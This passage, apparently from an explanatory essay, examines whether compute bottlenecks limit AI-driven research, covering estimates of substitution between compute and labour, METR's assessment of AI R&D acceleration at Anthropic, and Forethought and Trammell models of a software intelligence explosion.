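The data cannot show which version is right, mainly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

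An error in the ratio matters only if it changes over time, because the constant in the equation would absorb an error that was the same factor every year. Later figures from Denain and Wu suggest that the assumed ratio is far off. All research and development compute other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, seven times as much at Z.ai and more than three times as much at MiniMax. Some of what the press report called training was probably experimentation. Nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed since 2014.

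Whitfill and Wu also reran both versions on different subsets of the data and with other assumptions:

| Data used | σ, compute as input | σ, near-frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Other calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but in the other column the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements, and the estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be on either side of 1. The finding of strong substitution thus depends on how one calculates the price of compute, which involved guessing which chips each company used in each year. Whitfill and Wu add that if the version with plain compute were correct, controlling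 for training compute should not have changed its estimate, yet the estimate changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive.

In the near-frontier version, if the number of experiments stayed constant and additional researchers could contribute nothing without more of them, research effort would not have grown, however many people the companies hired. Efficiency still grew several-fold a year. In the Jones equation, steady growth from constant effort means that β is zero, so ideas would not have become harder to find. Growth per researcher would have fallen only because the additional researchers contributed nothing. It seems more likely that smaller experiments also count, or that leading companies ran more large ones than the constant ratio allows.

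### Is there a ceiling?

The dispute about σ matters most to forecasters who ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up software progress without new chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, progress with fixed compute has a maximum speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates this maximum assuming that compute and labour are equally important today. A σ of 0.5 limits progress to twice its present speed. A σ of 0.71, close to an estimate for American manufacturing, limits it to about 6 times, and a σ of 0.83 to 32 times. Estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so if AI research resembles them, even unlimited research labour could not speed up progress more than about 100-fold.

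Davidson thinks compute constrains AI research less than this suggests. Economists estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the forecasts apply it to changes of several orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates are also for the short run, and σ appears to be closer to 1 over longer periods, as firms find new ways to use whatever input has become plentiful. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.

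Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He argues that with abundant skilled labour, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design the rest better and optimise every part of its software. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. His estimates rest on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

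His most interesting argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments can therefore grow even if compute is fixed, which would remove the ceiling. But this doesn't justify a higher estimate of r from past data. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the compute savings partly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The β that researchers estimate from past data already reflects this offset, so raising r to account for it would count it twice.

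A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those near the scale of the largest models, which grow as fast as algorithms and chips allow. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it did not. But the world's total may be the wrong measure. One commenter noted that a company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the full scale, for half the cost of the model, as long as its research budget grows in step. The number of such experiments at the leading companies may therefore not have fallen.

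Whether small experiments are enough depends on the kind of improvement researchers are looking for. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits evidence that the gains from the Transformer grow with training compute, so a researcher who tested it only in very small models would have underrated it.

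History is also hard to reconcile with a low σ for plain compute. A commenter on Davidson's argument estimated that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and the labour at the frontier by three or four. Companies now spend a growing share of their money on chips, even as chips get cheaper. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour would long ago have become the bottleneck and that share would be shrinking. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple model but less so against the near-frontier one, in which the two inputs have grown at much more similar rates.

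He cautiously estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software progress could raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Later models have not resolved the question either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes experiment compute as an input but holds it constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out, while acknowledging that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour.

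### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that little more can be learned from existing data, so they propose assigning compute budgets at random. They also suggest testing how reliably methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. This would help show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary, but only a few companies could afford the large runs.

Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they would like AI companies to provide. They called the trials expensive and proposed using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment built for this, in which experimenters can change an agent's total budget and keep everything else the same. The agent decides how to divide the budget among data, training and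 evaluation.

Studies of agents so far show that compute helps little without good judgement. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, and its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five agents decide how to divide part of a fixed compute budget among experiments of different sizes. They generally did worse than under the standard procedure, which allowed three full-sized training runs, even though they had strictly more options.

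*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Among 312 runs with the same pairings of agent and model, those that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But nobody assigned the amounts at random, and agents may have used more compute because their searches were already going well. The correlation nearly disappeared among runs that used more than three-quarters of the budget.

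*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how far judgement can replace compute. In it, 24 human experts and 20 AI models worked on eight research tasks, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human attempt at each task, so it typically needed less than half the compute to reach the same score.

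This is evidence against a σ of zero, at least for small problems, because better choices saved more than half of the compute. However, Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback, and the disagreement is about the largest models, which use far more compute than a single chip running for 40 hours. The multiplier also measures time saved on one chip, which is not interchangeable with having more chips. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it cannot learn from one before starting the next.

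The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could provide a fairly good estimate of ε but would provide little information about σ. With ε at 0.67, doubling compute raises effort 1.59-fold if σ is 1 and 1.50-fold if σ is 0.5, and few managers could tell the difference. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the cases better, since effort would rise 2.1-fold if σ is 1 and 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5, but hardly anyone has managed a team that grew tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

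## How does AI assistance in research change the measurement?

AI agents now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them. Research effort there can therefore grow much faster than the number of staff, and headcounts understate it by a growing margin.

Measured productivity also depends on whether AI labour is counted. Suppose 1,000 researchers triple algorithmic efficiency each year. AI agents then let each researcher do the work of five, and efficiency increases ninefold a year, doubling the logarithmic growth rate. Growth per human researcher has doubled, but growth per unit of labour, human and machine combined, has fallen by 60%.

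The returns to research effort, r, depend on the same choice. If a company doubles its staff in a year while efficiency grows tenfold, r is 3.3. If each researcher also does the work of five by the end of that year, labour has grown tenfold and r is 1.

AI agents run on chips, so companies record their work as spending on compute. A study that measures labour by payroll and experiment compute by the compute budget will therefore count the agents' work as experiments.

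### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

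The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased Anthropic models contribute to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models.

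When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Epoch AI's public index shows steady progress at the frontier since September 2024, so the acceleration is much clearer at Anthropic than across the industry.

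METR guesses that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. One may be the delayed benefit from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are needed to calculate r. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is therefore better supported than its cause.

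### How much extra labour would that take?

If AI assistance did double the speed of progress, it must have increased research labour far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate software from training compute. Suppose each supplies half of the growth in capabilities. If capabilities start growing twice as fast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple. If software supplied two-thirds of the original growth, its progress must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra settles on a 2- to 3-fold increase in software progress because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

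If experiment compute is as important as labour (an ε of 0.5) and stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

That is enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising relative to its old trend to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10-fold. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12-fold, which supports the calculation only weakly because people are poor judges of their own speed.

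The next table follows a simple case for a year. Efficiency used to grow threefold a year and now grows ninefold. Both λ and β are 1, ε is 0.5, and the company keeps adding staff and experiment compute at the old rates. Each figure is a multiple of its value had the old trend continued.

| | At the start | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of efficiency | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Combined effort needed | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
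| Labour needed, human and machine | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Growth per human researcher | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growth per unit of labour | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Growth per unit of combined effort | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

If only people were counted as research effort, research productivity would appear to double relative to its trend and stay there. Measured against combined human and AI effort, productivity falls to a third of its trend within a year, and ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before. With a lower β of 0.5, labour would have to be 12 times its old trend after a year to sustain the new pace, instead of 36 times. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about β from a lasting acceleration if they could measure the increase in labour.

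Code is the easiest part of research labour to count, but it is a poor measure of the whole. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas production function, then eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies research output by about 2.8 (the square root of 8).

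Every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. They all depend on the assumption that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Experiment compute could also account for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can speed up research by running more experiments without making its training runs larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Allowing for experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

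A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Tadepalli's model sets software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the increase in logarithmic terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The extra labour would also have been much smaller than Cotra's estimate. With λ at 1, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of software progress, whereas labour alone would have to rise fourfold to do the same. This gives Anthropic a reason to buy compute, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic bought.

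### Why 1 is the threshold

People still direct the research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of it. If AI systems did all the research, growth in research effort would no longer depend on hiring, and the outcome would be very different depending on whether r was above or below 1.

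To see why, suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and that A measures how efficiently they run AI researchers. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many of them, so effort is proportional to A. Writing I = cA in the Jones equation, where c is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r (λ ÷ β) is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

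No such threshold exists while people do the research. Returns in the US economy were low, with an r of about 0.3, so each percentage point of growth required a large increase in research effort. The economy still grew fairly steadily because the number of researchers kept rising for reasons that had little to do with r.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with a hypothetical AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which the two systems write in three months. The third takes 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. All future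 doublings would then take eight months in total, so some physical limit would have to stop them.

The Jones equation gives the same pattern, since each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an r of 3, they take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency grows about 30-fold in under a year, so an r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress once AI does the research.

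The threshold is higher when experiments need compute that does not grow. In the Cobb–Douglas case, effort then rises only as A^(1−ε), and growth accelerates only if (1 − ε) × r is above 1. With ε at 0.67, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI is 0.96, well below that. Under their values, if AI did all the research, each doubling would take about 64% longer than the last.

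### Adjusting the historical estimates

Historical estimates mostly describe training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do with the available chips. That amount can rise when the same model needs less compute to run, when it runs faster, or when a better model does more useful work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson base their range of 1 to 4 on this reasoning in a 2025 Forethought analysis. They count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it increases AI's output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

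Figures on the efficiency of running models are scarce, but Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis in which the compute needed to run an image classifier at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, close to the 16 months OpenAI found for training. This gives some support for using training efficiency to estimate running efficiency, though the analysis covers only one task over five years.

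Eth and Davidson halved their range to account for fixed hardware, partly because experiments need compute and partly because past growth in compute opened up new scales at which nobody had yet looked for better algorithms. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at scales where they had already found the easiest improvements. Halving is the right correction for experiments' need for compute if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.67, the range of 1 to 4 would become 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below the threshold, even before any allowance for the lost opportunities at new scales.

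Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train each new model. They expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could cut training time to a third and still train a model with 10 times the effective compute.

A later paper from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a median r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This r already accounts for limited experiment compute and for AI systems becoming smarter, so the threshold is 1 without further correction. The paper treats every value in the range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that r is above 1 is ln 3.6 ÷ ln 9, or 58%, which the paper rounds to 60%.

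That probability is only as reliable as the range, which the authors chose partly by judgement. If they had set the median at 0.9 and kept the same ratio between the ends of the range, the probability would have been 45%. They have little confidence in the specific numbers.

In their simulations, AI first replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast. After that, r falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits a physical limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The initial jump contributes a lot to these results, so they are less sensitive to r than the equation alone would suggest.

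METR's findings partly test the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three steps: better models do more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first step surprised him most, because labour seems to have grown a great deal while capabilities advanced by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. If labour rises faster than A, growth can accelerate even when r is somewhat below 1. For example, if labour rises with the square of A, an r above 0.5 is enough.

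Davidson learned less about the second step. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But a ceiling at several times the present pace would not have shown up yet. On the third step, he reasons that if AI did not cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which would mean higher returns. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before METR's investigation, but is still unsure whether one will happen.

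### How many researchers can work at once?

All these calculations assume that the relationship between effort and progress stays the same however fast effort grows. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers always make progress 10 times as fast, even if they all start at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

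Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes anything that helps people or machines divide up research and combine the results, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them at the same time. In the Jones equation, this amounts to replacing I with the smaller of two quantities:

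growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) [min(I, P)]^λ

P is the most effort that researchers can use at once. If P is 5,000, doubling the number of researchers has its usual effect when I is 1,000, but when I is 10,000 it has no effect until P rises.

If AI does all the research, the outcome then depends on how fast P, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, increases. Suppose P is proportional to A^φ, while I is proportional to A as before. If φ (phi) is at least 1, P keeps up with the number of AI researchers and the usual threshold applies. If φ is below 1, P eventually becomes the limit, and growth is proportional to A^(λφ−β). Growth still accelerates if φ is above 1/r, but more slowly. If φ equals 1/r, growth settles at a constant rate. With an r of 2, for example, an explosion requires P to rise by more than 41% each time A doubles.

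Historical data provide little information about φ. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, P was larger than I, and the data show only how progress responds to more effort under that condition. An r estimated from a period when staff doubled every year may not hold when the number of researchers grows several-hundredfold in a few months.

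The historical estimates still have some value under his theory. An r below 1 rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, as in the standard model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the outcome also depends on φ, which nobody has measured. If P held back a field in the past, part of that field's measured effort achieved nothing, and the estimate of its r is too low.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so P could jump when they take over research. But they also share biases, so many identical copies may overlook the same idea. Trammell expects P to rise a lot at first but not without limit.

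Making researchers think faster avoids some of these problems. Cotra likens a tenfold increase in labour at Anthropic to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same speed-up. Faster thinkers can finish a sequence of steps sooner without having to divide it among more people. Experiments remain an obstacle either way, because many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

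Trammell suggests measuring the limit with AI agents. Researchers could give groups of agents, each a different size, the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress after a fixed time. Duplicated work is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find, because a larger group that makes more progress also reaches the harder problems sooner. Historical data on a single field have the same flaw, but an experimenter can start every group at the same level of efficiency and compare how long each takes to reach the next level.
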